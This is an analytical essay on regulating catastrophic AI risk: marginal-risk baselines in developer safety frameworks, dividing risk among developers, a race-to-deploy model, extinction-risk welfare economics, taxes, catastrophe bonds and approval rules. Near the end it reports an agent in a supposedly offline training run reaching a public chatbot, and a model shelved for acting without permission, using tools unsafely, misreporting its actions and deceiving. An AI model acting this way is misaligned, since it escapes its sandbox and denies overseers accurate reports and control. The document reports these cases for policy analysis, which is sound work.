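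A pre-AI baseline works best for dangers that existed before AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, past cases and expert reviewers, and then estimates how much risk the models add. According to the paper, loss of control over an AI system has no such baseline. Without AI that risk is zero, so all of it counts as added.

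*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also recommends using marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, but measuring it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It leaves open whether the baseline should include a company's own earlier systems or the systems its competitors will probably release. It warns that including competitors' systems could lead each company to behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

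### What developers' policies allow

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks that set out how they would handle catastrophic risks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The wording below comes from the versions in force at that time.

| Developer | Version | Wording | Effect |
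|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" | May lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" | May do the same, under four conditions |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security applied" | May lower its security level for a model that lacks such capabilities |
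| Meta | February 2025 | "would not occur without this particular model" | Treats a model as critical only if the catastrophe depends on it |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | "over and above currently available tools and information, including currently available open-weights models" | Considers what a model adds to these |
| Amazon | February 2025 | "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" | Counts only the excess, and "tools" might include other models |

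Meta's test is the most permissive as written. If two available models could each enable the same attack, removing just one would not prevent it, so neither model would be critical.

OpenAI attaches four conditions to its clause. It must rigorously confirm that a rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions do limit OpenAI, but the last one still ties OpenAI's minimum level of protection to the behaviour of its least careful competitor. In May 2026 OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework, which contains the clause, "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published in August,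 still applied the framework's "Critical" threshold to Astra.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The April 2026 version explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to add safety measures while others go ahead without them, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry. It says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but promises to stay in line with them where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the unconditional part includes keeping at least the company's existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic lists no change to this arrangement in its summaries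 of later revisions, up to version 3.3 in May 2026.

The clause in the table was an exception to Anthropic's earlier policy, which the company describes as a commitment to reduce its own models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. *Responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, makes the same point. A careless competitor could release Anthropic from its strictest safeguards under the old policy, while the new one promises those safeguards only if competitors are careful too.

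To use any of these clauses honestly, a developer has to judge how capable the rival's model is, how good the rival's safeguards are, and whether weakening its own safeguards would raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that developers can do this reliably. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, it had not yet determined whether its own model had passed the relevant threshold, and it knows far less about other developers' models. A developer under commercial pressure is also likely to err in its own favor.

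### Ten small increases

Suppose a safety board approves any model that adds no more than 10% to the risk left by the model before it. The risk starts at 1%, and the first release raises it to 1.1%. If each later release also adds the full 10%, the risk compounds to about 2.6% after ten releases and almost 11% after twenty-five, even though every release met the board's rule.

A fixed baseline would have stopped this process early. If the board had rejected any release that brought the risk more than 20% above its starting level, the second release, at 21%, would have failed. Competition makes the moving baseline worse. One developer releasing two models a year takes ten steps in five years, but five such developers, each comparing its model with the latest from anyone, take ten steps in one year.

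*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily make the overall risk from AI grow exponentially. It objects most strongly to doing this for open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, and calls it a "slippery slope". In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could let the whole industry's standards slip. They also scored every developer below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, so most outsiders would struggle to tell when the accumulated risk had become too high.

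A charge handles the ratchet better than an approval rule does. If each developer pays for the increase over the world as it stood just before its release, the ten bills cover 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 points and so on. Each bill is small, but together they cover the entire increase of 1.6 points.

The charge fails when the baseline includes models that nobody has released yet. If two developers are about to release equivalent models and each includes the other's model in its baseline, neither pays anything, even though the risk rises. Charging by release date would prevent this, but a developer that released its model on Monday would pay for the whole increase, while one that released an equivalent model on Tuesday would pay nothing.

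### When a rival's model makes no difference

There is a good argument for including existing models in the baseline. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a nerve agent, a company that withholds an equally capable one protects nobody and deprives its customers of the model's other uses. A charge for the full danger would penalise the company for harm it cannot prevent.

Comparing risks is also easier than measuring absolute risk. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to compare an AI system with the process it would replace when nobody knows the correct results, often because outcomes are delayed, unknowable or expensive to check. Catastrophes are an extreme case because they are too rare to provide useful statistics.

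But a rival's equally dangerous model makes a release harmless only in fairly special circumstances. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions:

- Attackers know about the rival's model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing by using the two models together.

They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely. An attacker may not know which model is least protected and may use the most famous one. For accidents, such as harmful medical advice, the damage grows with the number of people who use an unsafe model, so a second unsafe model adds to the damage.

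*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attacks the idea of marginal risk as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It compares AI developers with a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. Ten such laboratories with independent risks have a 9.6% chance each month of causing at least one pandemic. An eleventh adds 0.9 percentage points, almost as much as the 1 point it would add if it were the only one. So even by the standard of marginal risk, the carelessness of the other ten hardly excuses the eleventh.

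Williams and colleagues point out that people in biosecurity sometimes make the relative argument. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may count as a small addition. But that research is under strict regulatory oversight, and Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

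The relative argument becomes stronger as the total risk rises. The post's author reasons that, with three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A commenter disputes this, and is right when the risks are large. If three systems each carry an independent 80% chance of catastrophe, the first two create a total risk of 96%, and the third raises it to 99.2%, adding only 3.2 points, or about one-thirtieth of the total. A charge for added risk would therefore be lowest per system when the total risk was highest.

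### Dividing the risk between two developers

If two developers could each release a system that carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the amount each adds to the total risk depends on how the two risks combine.

If two systems each carry a 10% risk alone and fail independently, the total risk is 19%, and each adds 9 points to the other's 10%. If they share a flaw that makes them fail in exactly the same circumstances, the total is 10%, and neither adds anything to the other's risk. If each system is harmless alone but the combination carries a 10% risk, each adds all 10 points, because removing either one would remove the risk.

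The table compares the total risk with what a government would collect under different rules, in percentage points of risk.

| | Independent failures | Same flaw | Harm needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| Each pays for the risk it adds, given the other | 18 | 0 | 20 |
| Each pays its Shapley value | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| Each is fully liable | 20 | 20 | 20 |

When two systems each carry a 10% risk by themselves, charging each developer for the risk its system adds falls short of the total risk by the chance that both systems fail together. That chance is 1% if the failures are independent and 10% if they come from a shared flaw. If it were 5%, the total risk would be 15%, but each developer would add only 5 points, so the government would charge for 10 of the 15. To set the charges, an assessor needs to know how closely the failures are linked as well as each system's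 own risk.

The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, is the average amount a participant adds across every possible order of arrival. If two developers' systems share a flaw, each developer adds 10 points of risk if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it pays for 5. If the systems fail independently, each developer adds 10 points or 9, so it pays for 9.5. If harm requires both systems, each developer adds nothing if it comes first and 10 points if it comes second, so it pays for 5. The shares always add up to the total risk, and no developer can avoid paying by blaming a rival. The drawback is that someone has to estimate the risk of every combination of developers, including many that will never exist, and five developers already have 31 combinations.

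Full liability makes each developer responsible for the whole loss if its system was one of the causes. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal disease. Each mine's owner can truthfully claim that its precautions would have changed nothing, because the other four exposed the worker anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer that recognised a danger, guarded against it and then dropped the safeguard because a competitor had none.

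A charge also has to lead developers to the right decisions, which collecting the right total doesn't guarantee. In the shared-flaw case, suppose we measure each system's benefits in the same units as the risk, so that a benefit of 6 points exactly offsets a 6-point increase in the chance of catastrophe. Suppose also that each developer receives the benefits of its own system and initially expects the other to release.

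| Worth of the two systems | Best outcome | Charge for added risk | Shapley value | Full liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | Release neither | Both released | Neither released | Neither released |
| 6 and 6 | Release both | Both released | Both released | Neither released |
| 8 and 3 | Release both | Both released | Neither released | Neither released |

In the first row, the charge for added risk is correct for each developer, because neither could prevent any harm by withdrawing alone. Yet the charge still allows a 10-point risk for benefits of only 6 points. Like the factories around the dead lake, the two developers need someone to compare the two outcomes and move them together.

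The Shapley value avoids that trap but fails in the last row, where the two systems together are worth slightly more than the risk. The developer with the less valuable system leaves rather than accept a charge of 5 points. The other developer then faces the full 10 points and leaves too.

The Shapley value sets too low a charge when harm requires both systems. Suppose each system gives 7 points of benefit and carries no risk alone, but releasing both causes 10 points of harm. Releasing one gives a net benefit of 7 points, while releasing both gives only 4. The Shapley charge is 5 points each, less than either system's benefit, so both developers release. If each developer is instead charged for the risk its system adds, each owes 10 points when both release. One therefore withdraws, and the other then owes nothing.

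A limit on absolute risk removes the need to divide the total risk among developers, but it has to cover all of them together. If a hundred developers each keep their own risk to 1% and their systems fail independently, the combined risk is 63%. No single company can promise to keep the total below a limit. This is the sound part of Anthropic's reason for rewriting its policy. A government could set such a limit, but it would have to estimate the total risk and decide which developers may release which systems.

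The added-risk rule is the best of these for setting a charge when the other developer's decision is fixed, for example because its model is already public and nobody can recall it. When both decisions are still open, a regulator should compare the outcomes with neither system, one system, or both, and use the charge only to support the best outcome.

### A race in which the danger cancels out

Developers who expect their rivals to go ahead may ignore a catastrophe even when it would hurt them as badly as anyone else. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first circulated in December 2025, models two equal competitors racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI able to do all human cognitive work. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and the winner gets a prize worth V. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each competitor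 D. Time spent on safety research raises π, with diminishing returns. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

leader = π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower = −(1 − π) × D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π) × D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a competitor compares leading with following. Suppose the chance of safety is 80%, the prize is worth 50, the catastrophe costs each side 500, and deployment costs 10. The leader expects to lose 70 and the follower 100. A competitor that would otherwise come second therefore prefers to deploy first, although it expects to be much worse off than if nobody deployed. If the catastrophe costs 1,000 instead, the expected losses are 170 and 200, so leading is still better by 30.

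Tan derives three thresholds for the value of the prize. With the other numbers as before, they are:

| Minimum value of the prize | Catastrophe costs each side 500 | Catastrophe costs each side 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| For a competitor in the race to deploy | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| For the leader to break even | 137.5 | 262.5 |
| For both sides together to break even | 262.5 | 512.5 |

Tan calls the gap between the first two rows the "suicide region". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, because a worse catastrophe raises the break-even value without making anyone in the race more cautious. He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country avoids the war by holding back, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

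Competition between developers raises the baseline problem again, because each developer treats the catastrophe its rival would risk as part of the baseline and so counts its own added risk as zero.

In the model, the rival is certain to deploy, and the result depends heavily on this. Suppose instead that if a competitor waits, its rival deploys with probability q, and that if neither deploys, both get zero. With a catastrophic loss of 500, a competitor expects to lose 100 × q by waiting and 70 by deploying, so deploying first makes sense only if q is above 70%. With a loss of 1,000, q has to be above 85%. A larger catastrophe therefore does more to deter a competitor that thinks its rival might hold back, and a credible way to verify that the rival is waiting could stop the race. Tan acknowledges a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint is stable if the danger is large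 enough compared with the advantage of moving first. He replies that their players choose before the race begins, whereas his are already in it.

Competitors can race faster if each thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose a competitor thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. With a loss of 500, its expected loss is 100 if it leads and 150 if it follows, so the advantage of leading rises from 30 to 80. With a loss of 1,000, the advantage is 130, so greater danger speeds up the race in this case. Both competitors may believe their own system is safer, though at most one of them can be right.

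Tan also assumes that the catastrophe hurts both sides equally, that safety depends only on the time spent, and that the winner takes everything. The last assumption matters because neither side would have any reason to hurry if the loser received half of the prize. Tan argues that the cancellation still holds with more than two competitors, since the same loss appears in everyone's payoff. He places today's race between the US and China inside the suicide region, but as an illustration rather than a measurement.

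Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to share the prize, for instance through a treaty that redistributes the profits. In the example, the loser would need about 48% of the prize. The second is a financial liability that falls only on whoever deploys, set at twice each side's loss. In the example, a liability of 1,000 for an unsafe deployment raises the racing threshold from 12.5 to 262.5, the point at which deployment breaks even for the two sides combined. A liability of 500 would already close the suicide region as he defines it, by raising the threshold to 137.5.

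Nobody could collect the money after an existential catastrophe, so Tan wants developers to post it beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification. He concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, and recommends the largest feasible deposit. Even a partial deposit raises the threshold, because a developer that deploys without certification loses it regardless of what its rival would have done. If developers were instead charged only for the risk they add to a baseline that includes the rival's expected release, the charge would be zero and the threshold would stay at 12.5.

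## Deciding on a single system that could change the outcome

A forfeitable deposit still leaves the decision to the developer. When one AI system could transform the world economy or kill everyone, a government may want to make that decision itself. It can treat the system as a project, like a dam, and accept, delay or refuse it.

### Comparing the world with and without the system

The appraisal uses the welfare difference, with one addition. In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the politician Andrew Leigh multiplies each year's utility by a survival term, which is 1 while humanity exists and 0 after extinction. People rebuild after an ordinary disaster, but after extinction every later year counts for nothing. The analyst then works through five steps:

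1. Describe the world without the system, including economic growth, other dangers and what rival developers will probably release.
2. Describe the world with it, including benefits such as higher consumption and fewer deaths from disease.
3. Attach probabilities, as ranges where the evidence is weak.
4. Add up expected utility in each world and choose the higher total. Delay counts as a third world.
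5. Change each doubtful input until the verdict flips, and publish the value at which it does.

For the third step, *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, splits the chance of extinction into four probabilities. Transformative AI, which does every economically valuable task better than people, arrives with probability p₁. It takes over the main decisions with probability p₂, and its goals conflict with human flourishing with probability p₃. If its goals start out right, p₄ is the chance that it can't correct them when circumstances change.

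chance of extinction = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Setting all four probabilities to 50% gives a risk of 19%. Setting p₁ to 100%, p₂ and p₃ to 30%, and p₄ to 50% gives almost the same risk, 20%. But the chance of explosive growth under a safe AI is 6% in the first case and 10.5% in the second, so two people who agree on the risk may still disagree about whether to accept it. Growiec and Prettner call their probabilities rough guesses.

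### A large gain against a chance of extinction

Suppose a system would permanently raise everyone's consumption, but might kill everyone as soon as it starts. To compare the gain with the risk, an analyst has to know how much people value being alive. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) values a year of life in the US at about $250,000, roughly six times yearly consumption per person.

If death has a utility of zero and today's consumption and marginal utility are both 1, today's utility is 6. At consumption c, utility is 5 + c for η = 0, 6 + log c for η = 1 and 7 − 1/c for η = 2. The highest acceptable risk is 1 minus the ratio of utility without the system to utility with it.

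| Permanent rise in consumption | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17% | 0.17% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| Double | 14% | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Tenfold | 60% | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 14% | 7.7% |

η hardly matters for a 1% gain, so the analyst could use a marginal price. But it determines whether the government should accept a system that offers a tenfold gain. If assessors put the chance of extinction at 10%, the government should accept the system at η = 2 and refuse it at η = 3. Valuing the whole gain at today's marginal utility is the same as setting η to 0, and would justify a 60% chance of killing everyone.

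At η = 2, utility can't rise above 7, so even unlimited consumption adds only 1 to today's 6.

The table flatters the system, because it assumes that consumption would otherwise never grow. Jones has a fuller model in which consumption grows by 2% a year without AI. He finds these limits on a one-off extinction risk:

| η | AI raises growth to 10% | AI brings unlimited consumption at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
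|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The limits in the first column are low at η = 2 and 3 because people would become rich anyway, only later. Those in the last column are much higher because longer lives don't lose value as people get richer. Jones assumes that the yearly death rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. This very optimistic assumption raises the acceptable risk sixfold at η = 2. Appraisers who leave out medical benefits could therefore reject a system they should accept, and those who assume them too readily could make the opposite mistake.

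Jones published the work in a journal the following year as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024). His results allow far more risk than the 0.28% limit in one of Growiec and Prettner's baseline cases. Much of the gap probably comes from the value of being alive in each model. Growiec and Prettner assign zero utility to both bare subsistence and death. With η = 2, a person who consumes fifty times the subsistence level has 98% of the highest possible utility, so no gain in consumption could justify a risk above 2%. In Jones's version, an average American has 86% of the maximum, and the limit is 14%. Surveys of what people pay for safety support Jones's figure for small risks, but they can't show how people value extinction.

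The acceptable risk also depends on income. At η = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should accept a risk of up to 26% for a tenfold gain, compared with 13% for the average American. A decision for the whole world therefore has to account for people who would reasonably choose differently. Growiec and Prettner point out that the decision may fall to a few politicians and chief executives, whose careers suggest that they are unusually willing to take risks.

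### Using a risky system a little at a time

In a simpler model, Jones lets society choose how long to run a dangerous AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. A year of life is worth six years' consumption, so the first year's risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. The growth is worth 10%, so society should start using the AI.

But the value of life rises as people get richer. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. With log utility, that happens after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the accumulated risk is 33%. With η = 2, it happens after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never start, because the first year's risk is as bad as losing 12% of consumption.

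Each year's choice is nearly marginal here, so a price works as long as the analyst recalculates it. An analyst who kept using today's value of six would never stop, and extinction would eventually be almost certain. The rule does not help with a system whose whole risk comes from a single release.

### A tax when developers disagree about the risk

A government could still try to steer the decision with a corrective tax. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study a developer that expects less harm than the regulator does. The developer can sell its system to everyone in the first of two periods, or test it on a limited number of users and decide later.

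Suppose releasing a system is worth $10 billion to its developer and might do $2 trillion of harm to others. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 1%, and the developer puts it at 0.1%. If the developer has to pay for any harm that occurs, it expects to pay $2 billion on average, which is less than its gain, so it releases the system. The regulator expects $20 billion of harm and would have refused to allow the release. Charging the developer after the event leads to the decision the regulator would have made only if their estimates of the risk are close enough.

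Charging $20 billion in advance would stop this release. The difficulty is in the testing stage, because testers can cause harm too. In the model, the best number of testers is

testers = κ × (α × Λ × N ÷ κ)^(1 ÷ (1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ

where N is the population and κ is the number of testers that guarantees an answer. The chance of an answer with fewer testers is (testers ÷ κ)^α, with α between 0 and 1. Λ is the expected benefit per person of having the answer later, divided by the net harm from each tester now.

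With a population of 100 million, κ at 1 million, α at 0.5 and Λ at 0.01, the best test has 250,000 users. An optimistic developer expects the test to go well, so it thinks the information is worth more. If its Λ is 0.02, it wants a test with a million users. The right tax would have to correct for the developer's private beliefs, and a developer that knew this would pretend to be pessimistic to lower its tax.

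Guerreiro and colleagues instead propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first allows full release if expected benefits exceed expected harm, and otherwise allows a test on up to the optimal number of people. It then uses the test results to approve the system for everyone or withdraw it. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator and will test on as many people as the rule allows.

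Only a constant tax per user fails, and it fails when developers have different hidden beliefs. In the second stage, a simple tax also reaches the best outcome. The regulator sets it at zero for a beneficial system and takes all the revenue from a harmful one. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax schedule with sudden jumps can reproduce their rule in both stages. This tax is a prohibition in practice, because it confiscates revenue from any developer that departs from the best choice.

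They also judge welfare by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer is right and the regulator is too pessimistic, the rule will block good systems and still count as the best policy by that standard.

The May 2026 paper extends an earlier version by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) by letting the developer's own exposure to harm vary and discussing when each instrument suits real conditions. Taxes on actual damage work well when developers know much more than regulators, disagreement is small and courts can enforce payment. Testing and approval work better when disagreement is large or courts can't collect. The new version also cites Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a developer choosing to test before wider release.

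The paper also covers a release that nobody can reverse. In that case, the regulator allows systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbids the rest. The paper gets this result by giving the second period no weight, which also removes any reason to test. That assumption fits a system whose first use could be fatal, but not one that a laboratory can test safely before an irreversible release, where testing is especially valuable.

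### When the charge is more than a firm can pay

The earlier illustration put the expected harm from one system at $340 billion. A charge of that size would equal almost five years of OpenAI's revenue, based on the figure Axios attributes to unnamed sources in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026). OpenAI might raise the money by selling shares, since Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that month that it was seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. It could not pay the $3.4 trillion charge at the top of the assessors' range.

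Suppose a government can collect at most $68 billion, the right charge for the careful developer in the earlier comparison, whose risk was 1 in 50,000. The careless developer would then also pay $68 billion, instead of $612 billion. Precautions that cut its risk to 2 in 50,000 would prevent $476 billion of expected harm but would not reduce its charge.

If the government demands the full amount before release, the developer can't go ahead until the system's risk falls to 1 in 50,000. The charge then effectively bans any riskier system, even one whose benefits to the public would be worth trillions. Whether a developer can proceed depends on how much cash it can raise, not on whether its system is worth the risk.

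Guerreiro and colleagues model the problem by capping the tax at the developer's sales revenue. Charges after the event then fail in both periods, even when everyone agrees about the risk. Charges in advance still lead to the right release decision in the second period, but not the right amount of testing in the first. The two-stage rule is unaffected because it doesn't depend on collecting money.

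### Damages for a near miss

Tan's deposit is one way to charge for a catastrophe after which nobody could collect payment. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes another in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have become a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the larger harm the developer risked. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers have a reason to check the developers' precautions.

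The damages have to be very large because developers pay them only when a near miss happens. If a system has an expected catastrophic harm of $340 billion and a 1% chance of causing a near miss that reaches court, the damages must be $34 trillion to give the developer the right incentive. If that chance is 50%, $680 billion is enough. Near-miss liability therefore works best for dangers that often cause near misses, and does little about a system whose first serious failure is the catastrophe itself.

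The proposal has an advantage over a tax because a court can examine a failure that happened instead of relying only on a forecast. But the court still has to estimate how close the accident came to a catastrophe. Large penalties would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses, and regulators learn a great deal from reports of them.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could supply some of the money that developers lack. Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors in these bonds put money into a separate fund and receive high yearly payments, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes the same arrangement for AI developers.

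Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on a "Catastrophic Risk Index" of its safety practices, so safer developers would pay less. The commentary suggests that an industry consortium or standards authority could compile the index from the work of evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. A standards authority would be the safer choice, because a consortium of developers would be grading its own members, and each member would save money from a better grade.

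The bond also needs a trigger for payment. A court judgment is accurate but slow. An automatic trigger, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to resources above some limit, allows quick payment but may not be met in an actual disaster. A trigger based on losses across the whole industry avoids arguments over blame, but makes careful developers help pay for losses caused by careless ones.

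AI Frontiers gives a rough estimate of the market's size. If investors expect to lose 2% of the fund each year and want another four to six times that amount to compensate for the uncertainty, developers would pay 10% to 14% of the fund annually. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million, which might later grow to $3 billion to $5 billion.

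A fund of that size could compensate the victims of a serious cyberattack, but the incentive it creates is tiny compared with the possible harm. If a bad grade raised a developer's rate by 4 percentage points on $100 million of cover, carelessness would cost it $4 million a year, compared with the careless developer's $544 billion in extra expected harm.

The market price would also indicate little about the risk of extinction. Investors want compensation for losses they would live to experience, and extinction would leave bondholders no worse off than anyone else. The bonds could still reduce that risk indirectly if the safeguards that prevent insured disasters also help prevent extinction.

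### Approval and the value of waiting

Under an approval rule, the regulator decides directly whether a system is released. It has to know whether welfare is higher with the system than without it, and it needs the power to stop a release. It can also limit the number of users or pause the work while it learns more.

The system that raises consumption tenfold with a 10% chance of extinction shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose η is 2 and the risk comes from a 20% chance of a hidden flaw, which would have a 50% chance of killing everyone. Testing takes a year, is harmless and never finds a flaw in a sound system. The table shows average yearly utility, with future years discounted at 2%.

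| Decision | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Refuse permanently | 6.000 |
| Release now | 6.210 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 6.206 |
| Test for a year, with a 50% chance of finding a flaw | 6.456 |
| Test for a year and find any flaw | 6.706 |

Releasing now is better than never releasing, but running either useful test first is much better than both. Waiting a year gives up little on average, while the test can prevent an irreversible loss. A pause without research or testing only postpones the same risk.

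If the system turns out to have been safe, the delay deprives each person of a gain worth 0.9 of a year's consumption, or about $36,000 for an American at Jones's figures. If the system would improve medicine, some people it could have saved also die during the delay. In Jones's optimistic case, AI prevents one death per 200 people every year. Counting only people now alive, a year's wait is then worthwhile only if it lowers the extinction risk by more than half a percentage point. This is a strong objection to long delays for systems whose total risk is well below that, if the medical benefits are real and would arrive at once.

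Jones notes that it may be best to wait while safety work lowers the risk. Tom Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends the model to cover pauses. In 2025 he corrected an error in the code, and the corrected results favour a pause in some cases where the original results did not.

Other economists disagree about when to adopt AI because they make different assumptions about how people learn about its risks. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman favour delay when people learn about disasters simply as time passes, while Joshua Gans finds that faster adoption can be better when people learn from using AI and can reverse the decision. The decision can't be reversed after an existential catastrophe, so Gans's argument applies mainly to lesser harms.

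Testing and training can also be dangerous. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring flagged the behaviour after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. Approval at release would come too late for dangers like these, so a regulator would also need to approve the most dangerous training runs and tests.

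### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Eight days later, OpenAI confirmed it had shelved the planned October release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Internal tests had found that the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Rai (2026) adds that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

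The model was better in one respect, because it was less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within limits, and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain as calling the bar "extremely high" for models that OpenAI ships to users.

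This was a yes-or-no decision based on tests, much like the second stage of Guerreiro and colleagues' rule. OpenAI didn't have to put a price on deception or publish a probability of catastrophe. The decision also left the company free to fix the model and test it again.

OpenAI's refusal is weaker evidence that developers can be trusted to decide for themselves. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, and the press accounts give no scores that an outsider could check. It also gave up fairly little by refusing, since it had added two other models to the GPT-6 line the week before and said more would follow soon. A company whose survival depended on a single release would face much greater pressure to approve it.

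### Wrong refusals and weak probabilities

A regulator that refuses a safe system does harm that few people will notice. Patients who die because a treatment arrived late don't know that an AI system would have discovered it sooner, while everyone can see the victims of a bad approval. Officials who want to avoid blame will therefore refuse too often. Publishing the comparison of outcomes with and without the system would help, because it puts the lost benefits on record.

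The case for refusal also depends on the developer's rivals. At η = 3, a government should refuse a tenfold gain with a 10% risk of extinction. But suppose a rival might respond to a refusal by releasing a similar system with a 20% risk, and approval would prevent this. Approval is then better if the rival is more than about 19% likely to release its system after a refusal. This argument for approval fails if the rival would release its system even after an approval.

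A ban may require a less precise probability than a tax, although critics can also fairly object that the probability is no more certain when a regulator uses it for a ban. The assessors' earlier range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 is far too wide for setting a tax. But if the system would permanently raise consumption by 1%, the highest acceptable risk is about 1 in 600, so the regulator should approve it whichever estimate in the range is right. If it would raise consumption by only 0.1%, the limit is about 1 in 6,000, which lies inside the range, and the critics are right that the evidence is too uncertain to decide whether to approve it.

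In that case, a temporary refusal is easier to defend than a permanent one if testing can narrow the range. A government can reverse a mistaken refusal but not an extinction. It may never discover the mistake, though, because a system that nobody uses produces little evidence that it was safe. A refusal should therefore come with an expiry date and a list of the tests that could change the decision.
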